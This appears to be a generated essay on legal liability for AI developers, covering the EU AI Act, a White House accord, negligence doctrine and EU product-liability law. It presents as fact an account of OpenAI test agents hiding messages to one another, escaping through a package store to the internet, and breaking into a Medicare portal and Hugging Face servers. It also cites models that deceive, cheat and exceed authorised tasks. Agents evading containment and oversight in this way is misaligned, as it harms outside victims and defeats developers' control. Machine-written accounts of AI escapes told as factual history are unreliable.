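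Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission accepts some developers' reasoning and rejects others', its decisions could gradually establish what result is good enough.

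The Act's longer-term plan relies on harmonised standards, which Europe's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a developer that meets one of these standards is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Commission's original request, in 2023, covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline even for those systems, whose uses are much narrower. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. The code was supposed to be a temporary substitute for a standard on general-purpose models, but it may have to serve for some time.

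### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no equivalent law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord, which sets out four layers of control.

In the first layer, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. The monitoring covers areas like cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must make sure its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

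The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline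 for finishing their work. The companies will hire them before the standards exist, and will write those standards themselves.

Professional auditors have objected to the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She also wants assessors to work from defined criteria. Under the accord, they assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company set its monitoring to raise an alarm only after an agent had tried to enter 1,000 outside computers, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm worked.

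Desai has a commercial interest, because she runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring qualified assessors. Another auditor openly acknowledges the same interest in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Its summary presents a credible audit market as protection for both the public and careful auditors, whom careless ones could otherwise undercut. The objection still holds, since anyone can check it against the accord's wording. Illinois has already addressed part of it by writing independence rules into law.

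Defined criteria are starting to appear in the private market. Desai describes a joint scheme from the certification company AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' association. It combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

The federal government also reviews models before release, but outsiders cannot judge the reviews. An executive order in June asked for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September a coalition letter asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the reviews, which the government had kept confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). It may be reasonable to keep the details of a weapons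 test secret, but if the pass mark is secret too, a person whom the model later harms cannot cite it.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

Most of these rules depend on frameworks that developers write themselves. Such a framework can work as a testing standard, but the company that has to meet it can either apply it strictly or rewrite it.

OpenAI applied its own standards strictly in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A standard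 can evidently change what a company does even if the company wrote it itself. SB 53 may have added pressure, since it obliges OpenAI to follow its published framework, but OpenAI chose what the framework required.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models' dangerous abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping would achieve little if its competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, and a pause by the most careful developer could even leave the field to less careful ones. But a company could use the same reasoning to excuse skipping almost any expensive precaution that its rivals had not taken. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision among its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe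 AI company".

SB 53 lets a developer materially change its framework without the state's approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. By contrast, a carmaker whose new model would fail a federal crash test at 35 miles an hour cannot lower the test speed to 30 by publishing a justification.

### Numbers, but hardly any pass marks

The three state laws, the AI Act, its code and the accord set no numerical pass mark for a model's safety. Computing power and revenue determine which models and companies the state laws cover, while the 50 victims and the $1 billion determine how large a disaster must be to count. None of these figures limits how likely such a disaster may be. If a developer estimated that its model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to one, it could not learn from SB 53 whether that was low enough for release. Britain's nuclear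 regulators do publish limits of this kind.

One company, xAI, did adopt numerical pass marks. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 required that, before release, a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a published test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider could easily apply the MASK standard, but it is very undemanding, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have met it.

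| Instrument | Who defines "good enough" | What the developer must test | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Catastrophic risk, by its own methods | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The same | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's law, with audits from January 2028 | The developer | The same | A yearly independent auditor and state officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
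| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, but the Commission can challenge its reasoning | Systemic risks, including the four that the code names | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or withdrawal of the model |
| White House Accord | The developer | Abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
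| Federal review before release | Not public | Not public | Federal agencies | Not public |
| Company frameworks | The developer | Whatever it has chosen | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | A delayed or shelved release, unless the company changes the rule |

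## How does a court judge reasonable care when there is no accepted test?

A person harmed by an AI model in 2026 will rarely be able to name a pass mark that the model failed, because developers set most of the pass marks themselves. A court can still judge whether the developer took reasonable care, contrary to premise 1 of the argument about strong AI. Courts were deciding negligence cases long before anyone wrote technical standards. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man ignored his neighbours' repeated warnings that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire damaged nearby buildings. Agricultural engineers had not yet written a standard for storing hay. The court asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, and the man lost.

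The jurors in Vaughan v Menlove (1837) knew enough about hay to judge whether a man had stacked his safely, but few jurors today know how to test an AI model. They need evidence about what other companies do, what precautions cost and what experts would have expected.

### The tugboats without radios

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the leading American decision on whether following industry custom is enough to show reasonable care. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast because they had no working radio receivers to pick up the weather warnings. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, and several earlier decisions had treated an industry's usual practice as the standard of care. Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the tug owners. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts can therefore consider custom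 as evidence of what is reasonable, but they set the standard themselves.

A developer therefore cannot excuse skipping a test just by showing that its competitors skip it too. Hand's case was easy in one respect, though, because everyone knew that storms sank barges, radios were on sale, and a captain who heard the forecast could stay in port. A plaintiff who complains that a developer never tested its model for deception has to show that a suitable test was available and would probably have revealed the problem. That is difficult when some models can detect that they are being tested.

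Custom also deserves less weight in a young industry. Hurwitz and Lu point out that its value comes largely from accumulated experience, and AI developers have had little time to accumulate any. Courts defer heavily to custom when they judge doctors, who must practise as competent members of their profession do. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will treat AI engineers the same way, because engineers don't belong to a licensed profession that can discipline its members.

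### Weighing the cost of a test against the harm

Hand returned to the subject in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. He wrote the question of reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

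*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful value of *P* is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability. Suppose that a set of tests costs $50 million and the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 billion. The tests are worth their cost if they cut the probability of disaster by more than:

$50 million / $10 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

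A cut from 2% to 1.5% would just break even. Suppose the experts' estimates of the reduction range from 0.01 to 5 percentage points.

| Reduction in the probability of disaster | Expected benefit | Was it careless to skip the $50 million tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $1 million | No |
| 0.5 points | $50 million | Break-even |
| 5 points | $500 million | Yes |

The formula gives opposite verdicts depending on which expert's estimates the court uses. Estimates for AI could plausibly vary this much because experts can disagree about both how likely the disaster is and how likely the tests are to reveal the fault that would cause it. A carmaker can estimate both probabilities from crash records and past brake tests.

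The calculation is still useful when the estimates are uncertain. A juror who found both experts equally believable could average their estimates, which gives a reduction of about 2.5 points and a benefit of $250 million, five times the cost of the tests. The higher estimate needs only about a 10% chance of being right to justify the tests. This makes the calculation easy to abuse, since a plaintiff could win by finding one expert with a frightening estimate. American judges can limit this abuse somewhat by examining an expert's method before the jury hears the opinion and excluding the opinion if the method is unreliable.

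The formula also works much better for cheap precautions. If a check costs $500,000 and the possible loss is still $10 billion, the check breaks even if it reduces the probability of that loss by 0.005 percentage points, so both experts would have to agree that the developer should have done it. A plaintiff's lawyer will therefore look for a small precaution that the developer failed to take, such as reading an alert, before arguing about a $50 million testing programme. American jurors seldom see the formula. The judge usually tells them to decide what a reasonably careful person or company would have done, and they weigh the costs and dangers informally.

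### What 107 cases show about standards

Hurwitz and Lu found that standards rarely decide cases even when they exist, which suggests that courts can judge care without one. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" close to the word "liability", then read the results and kept cases that discussed the relevance of a standard in some depth. The 107 cases they kept involved products as varied as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. A defendant's compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and a breach was rarely enough by itself to make the defendant liable.

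In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an electrical safety code and the power company's own rules as evidence of whether the company had been careful, but not as binding. It gave more weight to the company's breach of a condition in a government permit. In the Texas case *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), state law presumed that a carmaker was not liable if it had met the federal safety standards. The plaintiffs could overcome that presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate to protect the public.

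Hurwitz and Lu say that their survey is incomplete and too small for statistical analysis, and they do not count how often each result occurred. They searched only reported decisions, so they missed the many cases that settled. They also used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft the relevant parts of the article, which they then revised. The article still contains at least one error, a footnote citing "*Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*", which is apparently a blend of two separate cases that they cite correctly elsewhere. Anyone relying on a particular citation should check it. The general finding is more secure because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and with the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a product can meet every safety regulation and still be defective.

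The survey also shows how courts handle cases that no existing standard fits. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), an expert relied on "equivalent" standards because none covered the machine directly. The judge let the jury hear him and decide how much weight to give his opinion. An AI expert could similarly draw on established practice in computer security. Judges are less patient with experts who cite a standard without applying it to the facts.

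What a standard can prove may depend on when it was published. A Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry had known in 1974. In another case, a federal court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible earlier. If an AI testing standard appears in 2028, a person injured in 2026 could probably use it as evidence that the test it describes was already possible, but would need other evidence that a careful developer would have known to run it.

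A company's own rules can count against it too. Courts have accepted a departure from the defendant's usual safety practice as evidence of negligence, especially where the departure increased the danger. If a developer promises in its published framework to stop testing after a security alert and then continues, it gives the plaintiff good evidence. This gives developers another reason to keep such promises vague.

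### What the legal tests need from testing

A plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that foreseeability matters in claims for negligence, product liability and strict liability, and that AI companies often say they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. Test results are valuable evidence of foreseeability. If a developer's own tests showed that a model sometimes broke into outside computers, the company would struggle to argue that a real break-in was unforeseeable.

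In a negligence case, the court considers what the developer *should* have known as well as what it did know, which limits any advantage the developer could gain by not testing and so knowing less. But the court then has to decide how much testing a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when there is no accepted amount.

Much also depends on how precisely the court describes the harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue that an injury was unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new or obscure, and thinks this a poor reason to excuse them. Many people could have predicted that an agent built for hacking might hack the wrong target, even though hardly anyone could have predicted that an agent would hide messages in folder names. Abungu wants courts to apply clear general rules, favourable to plaintiffs, when deciding whether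 a developer owed a duty of care, and to leave the detailed facts for deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote from its conduct. Leaving the details until then seems right, because a machine that finds unexpected solutions will nearly always cause harm in an unexpected way.

Testing matters less under the rule of negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as a failure to take reasonable care. The rule applies only if the law is specific, the plaintiff belongs to the group it protects, and the harm is the kind it aims to prevent. A New York court applied the rule in 1920 to a traveller who went out at night without the lights the law required. Six years later the same court refused to infer negligence just because a doctor had no licence, since a missing licence does not show that the treatment was bad.

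California's SB 53 fits this rule awkwardly. A developer that fails to publish its safety framework resembles the unlicensed doctor, because the omission does not show that the model was dangerous. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework looks more like the traveller without lights. But SB 53 concerns only catastrophes, so a court might decide that the law does not aim to protect someone who suffers a smaller loss. A law that required a specific test and banned the release of any model that failed it would help plaintiffs much more.

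Product liability offers another route if the court accepts that the AI system is a product. In many states, the plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. The plaintiff can do this by comparing designs, without an agreed pass mark. In the simulated hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Claude Opus 4.8. A plaintiff's lawyer could use that difference to argue that a safer design was possible. The defence would answer that Opus 4.8 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so the difference may only reflect its weaker hacking ability rather than a safer design. A fair comparison needs two models of similar ability and a test that neither recognises as a test.

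Some courts use other tests for defects, such as whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer cannot defend its design by showing that it met industry standards, because liability there depends on whether the product was safe, however careful the manufacturer was.

### A verdict against Tesla and a settlement by Character.AI

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury decided such a case without a testing standard. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold the system and not guarded against foreseeable misuse.

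Before the trial, Tesla wanted to use SAE J3016, an engineering document that sorts driving automation into levels, to show that its system was only "level 2", which requires the driver to supervise at all times. The plaintiffs objected that this would prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed it. J3016 defines terms but contains no test method or passing standard. It helped Tesla argue that McGee was responsible, but Tesla could not use it to show that the company had done enough to keep a driver like him watching the road.

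In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and awarded about $43 million in compensation against the company, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, the case was before a federal appeals court in July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked that court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. They argued mainly that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

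The verdict is good evidence that a jury can reach a decision without an accepted standard. It is weaker evidence that the next jury would agree, because a general finding of fault doesn't show other carmakers which test or safeguard would have been enough. Tesla has had more success in a different kind of case. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported that a federal appeals court undid a class action in which customers accused the company of misleading them about its cars' self-driving abilities.

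In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of her teenage son, who had formed a close attachment to one of them. She argued that the company had failed to build in protections for children. The company contended that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge refused to accept that argument at such an early stage and let the main claims go ahead. A trial might have explored how a careful company would test for emotional dependence, which is much harder to measure than braking distance. But news outlets reported in January 2026 that the company had settled this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms.

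Most claims end in settlement. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe this as a bottleneck, because judges develop this part of the law only through the cases that reach them. Character.AI and its rivals may have changed their products in response to the lawsuits, but no court has told them how much testing would have been reasonable.

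### What OpenAI knew before its agents broke out

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 would be a better test of negligence law, because the company has published much of what it knew and when. The agents got out mainly through Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. Agents running tests had access to the store, which had access to the internet. This timeline combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

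| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another in the store and used it to reach the internet | One internal team saw examples of both |
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | A later review had found the break-in by 12 August |
| 27 June | Used the messages to move through OpenAI's network | A security tool raised an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
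| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Security staff closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, then tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Found new ways out and broke into Hugging Face | The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They were looking for answers to a hacking test.

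If Hugging Face sued, its lawyers would hardly need to discuss testing standards. They would argue that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, and should not have restarted it in July before finding out how the agents had reached the internet. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would have cost $500,000 in idle computers and a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. By Hand's formula, OpenAI should have paused if doing so would have cut the chance of a break-in by more than 2.5 percentage points. A jury could easily find that agents already moving through the network posed that much danger.

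The lawyers would also ask why the people in charge of the July response did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signs. It also says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe. The company had deliberately switched some safeguards off for the test.

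OpenAI reduced the safeguards to measure what the model could do, and it could reasonably argue that a test with every protection on might have missed a dangerous ability. It could also point out that other developers do the same. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during tests. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice is not a complete defence, but a jury could still find it persuasive.

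The company could also argue that nobody foresaw such an escape, but this defence looks weak for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, and the agents did use several security flaws that were unknown at the time. However, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar accident in May 2024. In their hypothetical example, researchers assessing a model ask it to write a computer worm, a program that spreads itself, and the worm escapes the test and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for careless containment. By July 2026, OpenAI also had evidence from its own network.

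OpenAI has a stronger argument on causation. It closed a known route in early July, but the agents found others on the day it finished rebuilding the store, so a short pause on 27 June might have changed nothing. Hugging Face would have to show that a careful company would have done more, such as keeping the tests offline until it understood the problem or having another system watch the agents. OpenAI has since tightened its controls. American rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove negligence, but allow them as proof that a precaution was possible if the defendant denies that it was.

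The defence could also argue that others share the blame, because the agents used Hugging Face passwords that people had left exposed on the internet and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own software. *Acting with AI* (2026) rejects the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses the people behind it, but also argues that the law need not hold one party responsible for every harm. Courts can divide responsibility, as the *Benavides* jury did. Hugging Face might also recover less than it hoped, because American negligence law mainly protects people and property and often does not allow compensation for purely financial losses.

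A claim over the Medicare portal would be weaker. The agent broke in eight days before the June alert, so that alert cannot show that OpenAI was careless at the time. OpenAI already had the May observations and also ran this agent without the usual safeguards, but the agent's job was ordinary research, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The company's delay in reporting the break-in is harder to defend. It had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September. If a criminal had used the same weakness between those dates, the victims could have argued that a prompt warning would have protected them.

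So a court could judge OpenAI's care in the Hugging Face case from alerts, decisions and dates. Premise 1 is false as a general claim, but it is closer to true when a developer had no warning and is accused of testing too little. The court then has to decide whether more testing would have found the fault, and for a rare disaster there may be no good evidence either way.

### When careful developers still cause harm

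Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. Some risk will remain, since developers cannot show that a model will never do something terrible. But negligence law has never required anyone to eliminate risk. Courts can distinguish careful drivers from careless ones even though careful drivers sometimes kill people.

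Under negligence law, a careful defendant does not have to compensate its victims. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, and that taking every sensible precaution would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The remaining expected loss is $20 million. A developer that took all the precautions would owe nothing if the disaster happened, and the victims would bear the whole $10 billion. The developer would also have little reason to count that $20 million when deciding how many such models to release. This is the main argument for strict liability.

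Reasonable care can include not releasing a model, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer that runs every known test may still be liable. A plaintiff could argue that the remaining danger was too great for any careful company to accept. But a jury would then have to weigh a small chance of disaster against the model's usefulness to millions of people, and courts are much more comfortable judging whether a company should have taken a particular precaution than whether it should have been in that business.

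Legal scholars disagree about how much these gaps matter. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence for the large models behind today's AI, partly because it is the most general and flexible claim available. He, van der Merwe and Anderljung also accept that negligence has serious limits. A victim may never learn that AI was involved in a fraud, a case can take years, and a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets. If forced to choose, the three would probably prefer regulation to lawsuits for governing the most capable models. The limit on assets is a particular problem in the largest disasters. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $10 billion of damage can pay at most half, even if its negligence is beyond dispute.

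## Is a developer excused if no test could have found the defect?

Unlike negligence law, European product liability law lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But under an exception called the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect.

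This defence could have a perverse effect for AI, because the harder a model is to test, the easier it should be for its developer to argue that nobody could have found the defect. Whether the defence works that way depends on what counts as finding a defect, and courts have interpreted it narrowly.

### The compromise of 1985

The defence comes from Article 7(e) of the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which each member state had to write into its own law. The European Commission had first proposed making manufacturers pay even for defects nobody could have known about. In 1979 an advisory committee objected that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and might discourage innovation. The Commission argued that consumers would otherwise bear the risk of the unknown, as the High Court of Justice recounted in *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001).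 The final directive included the defence but let member states leave it out.

Britain worded the defence more leniently in a 1987 act, which excused a manufacturer if a producer of similar goods could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice, arguing that this wording turned strict liability back into negligence. The Commission lost in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because it could not cite any British judgment that had applied the act that way.

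The court nevertheless defined the defence strictly. The manufacturer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. What the manufacturer knew and what its industry usually did are irrelevant. An AI developer therefore cannot rely on the fact that no competitor ran a certain test if published research had already explained how to run it.

The knowledge counts only if it was accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the court, thought it would be unreasonable, for example, to expect a European manufacturer to know about the work of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. But he also thought that a single scientific opinion could make a danger foreseeable, even if every other expert disagreed. AI researchers have published warnings about a very wide range of failures, mostly in English and online,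 so few kinds of failure are likely to be missing from the literature.

### Infected blood and exploding bottles

The *National Blood Authority* case is the most useful precedent for AI because it concerned a danger that everyone in the field knew about but nobody could detect. It involved 114 people who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions in or after March 1988. Doctors already knew that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis, but scientists had not yet identified the virus. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) notes that no screening test was available until 1989. Britain introduced routine screening in September 1991. The first version of the test caught about 90% of donations infected with one strain of the virus, but only about 30% of those infected with the others.

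The blood authority argued that it could not have discovered the infection in any particular bag. Mr Justice Burton held that this made no difference. Once a risk is known, a manufacturer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. He quoted a judge in an earlier English case, *Richardson*, who thought a defendant could not rely on the defence for a known type of defect just because there was "no test which is able to reveal its existence in every case". Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result over a mineral water bottle that exploded because of an undetectable crack. Bottlers had long known that refillable bottles of fizzy drinks could burst.

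The authority had a reasonable argument, because Article 7(e) refers to discovering "the existence of the defect", which could easily mean the defect in the bag that made somebody ill. Making the authority pay also could not help it find infected bags when no test existed. Burton replied that the directive was meant to make compensation easier, and that a supplier can insure itself against a danger it knows about. On his reading, the defence protects manufacturers only from unknown dangers, and the authority's reading would have extended it to known ones.

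Burton's judgment does not bind courts in the EU, and the law firm CMS, in *The Hepatitis C case*, questioned his view that a court should ignore whether a defect was avoidable when deciding whether a product was defective. That is a separate issue from the defence, which has a poor record elsewhere too. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, reports that no manufacturer is known to have used it successfully in a German case in 40 years.

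### Which AI failures are still unknown?

An AI model that sometimes deceives its users is more like the blood supply than like a new drug with an unsuspected side effect. Gray Swan's published tests show that Claude Opus 5.5, for example, occasionally cheats. Anyone could therefore have known that it would cheat on some customers' tasks, even though nobody could have predicted which ones. By Burton's reasoning, Anthropic would have no development-risk defence when it did. It would not help that researchers cannot fully explain why models cheat, since doctors in early 1988 could not identify the virus either.

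Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how broadly the court describes the defect. If the defect is "AI models sometimes do harmful things", everyone knows about it and the defence can never succeed. If it is the exact sequence of steps that led to the damage, the defence will nearly always succeed, because hardly anyone will have described that sequence before. Burton chose a level in between, treating the defect as infection with hepatitis C, which is much more specific than "blood can be dangerous" but covers every infected bag. The equivalent for AI is probably a recognisable kind of misconduct, as in these examples for a model released in January 2027.

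| What the model does | What was public before its release | Would the defence work? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes another team's file to free up storage | Gray Swan had published a test run in which an agent did this | Probably not |
| Breaks into an outside company's computers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins | Probably not |
| Starts cheating after seeing other agents cheat | Vaid had published experiments showing this in November 2026 | Probably not, but it might have worked for a model released in 2025 |
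| Causes a kind of harm that nobody had described | Nothing | Possibly |

A developer that publishes a new kind of failure therefore weakens the defence for itself and for every competitor, which gives it some reason to keep quiet. Burton suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished research held in a company's own laboratory. Taken literally, his suggestion would let Google use the defence for a danger that only OpenAI had documented. A court would be much less likely to let OpenAI plead ignorance of its own research, and OpenAI's victims would have a strong negligence claim in any case. Secrecy is also risky because outside testers may publish the same finding first.

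Developers may do better to argue that a model with a well-known weakness isn't defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and Burton accepted that the public can knowingly tolerate a risk, as it does with alcohol. The blood authority could not use this argument because nobody had warned patients, and doctors' knowledge did not count. AI companies do warn users that their models make mistakes, so someone who has read such a warning can hardly be surprised by a wrong date in an essay. It is much less clear that the same person has accepted the risk of an agent emptying a bank account, and a bystander who has never used the model has not accepted any risk from it.

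### What the new Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (originally 9 December, corrected in May 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the old rules still apply to that version, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules. The new Directive settles this by including software in its definition of a product, but it exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill to carry out the Directive, confirms that the rules cover software, including AI systems, however the maker supplies it.

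Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence but extends the period it considers. Under the 1985 Directive, a court considered what science could have revealed when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new version also covers the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 with a flaw that nobody could have found. In June, researchers publish a way to detect the flaw, and in September the model injures someone. If the developer still runs the model on its own servers, it can no longer rely on what was known in January.

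The defence could be short-lived for a popular model. Testers would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks, but a busy service could trigger it several times within a day of release. A developer with good records could then find the fault, as long as the failure left a recognisable trace. The first few victims might go without compensation, but later ones would have a much better claim.

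Article 11(1)(e) leaves some doubt about timing because it lists the release *or* the period of control, and a developer might argue that it can choose whichever suits it. The German bill rules out that argument by using the moment when the product left the maker's control. That moment is harder to identify for models that customers download, and courts will have to decide. The developer could argue that its control ended with the download, since it cannot reach the customer's copy. The customer could reply that the developer was still able to offer an update, which is enough for control under the Directive.

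Expense may not be an excuse either. The Directive makes the defence depend on whether knowledge at the time was good enough to reveal the defect, and does not mention the cost of the search. Repeating a long test millions of times would be very expensive, but it would require no new knowledge. A developer that could have found a defect this way would struggle to prove it was undiscoverable, although a court might hesitate to expect a search on that scale.

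### Who has to prove what

The new rules on evidence also weaken the perverse effect. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers who mostly write for companies facing such claims, point out that a developer may have to organise the evidence so that people can understand it. Handing over millions of raw test transcripts might not be enough.

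A court must also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Complexity that makes a model hard to test can therefore help an injured claimant. The developer may rebut the presumption. It may also rely on the development-risk defence, but it bears the burden of proving that defence, so it should lose if the judge cannot tell whether anyone could have found the defect.

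The two sides could settle some of these disputes by experiment. The developer would give independent experts the exact version of the model that caused the harm, and the experts would look for the defect using only methods that were public at the relevant time. If they found it, the defence would normally fail. The developer would object that the experts had the advantage of knowing what to look for, but the legal test is whether the defect could be discovered, not whether a typical tester would have thought to look for it. A failed search would support the defence but not prove it, because better experts might have found the defect.

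### Harms that the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The Directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have used these rules against OpenAI even if the break-in had happened in Paris. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so accidents during testing will often fall outside the Directive.

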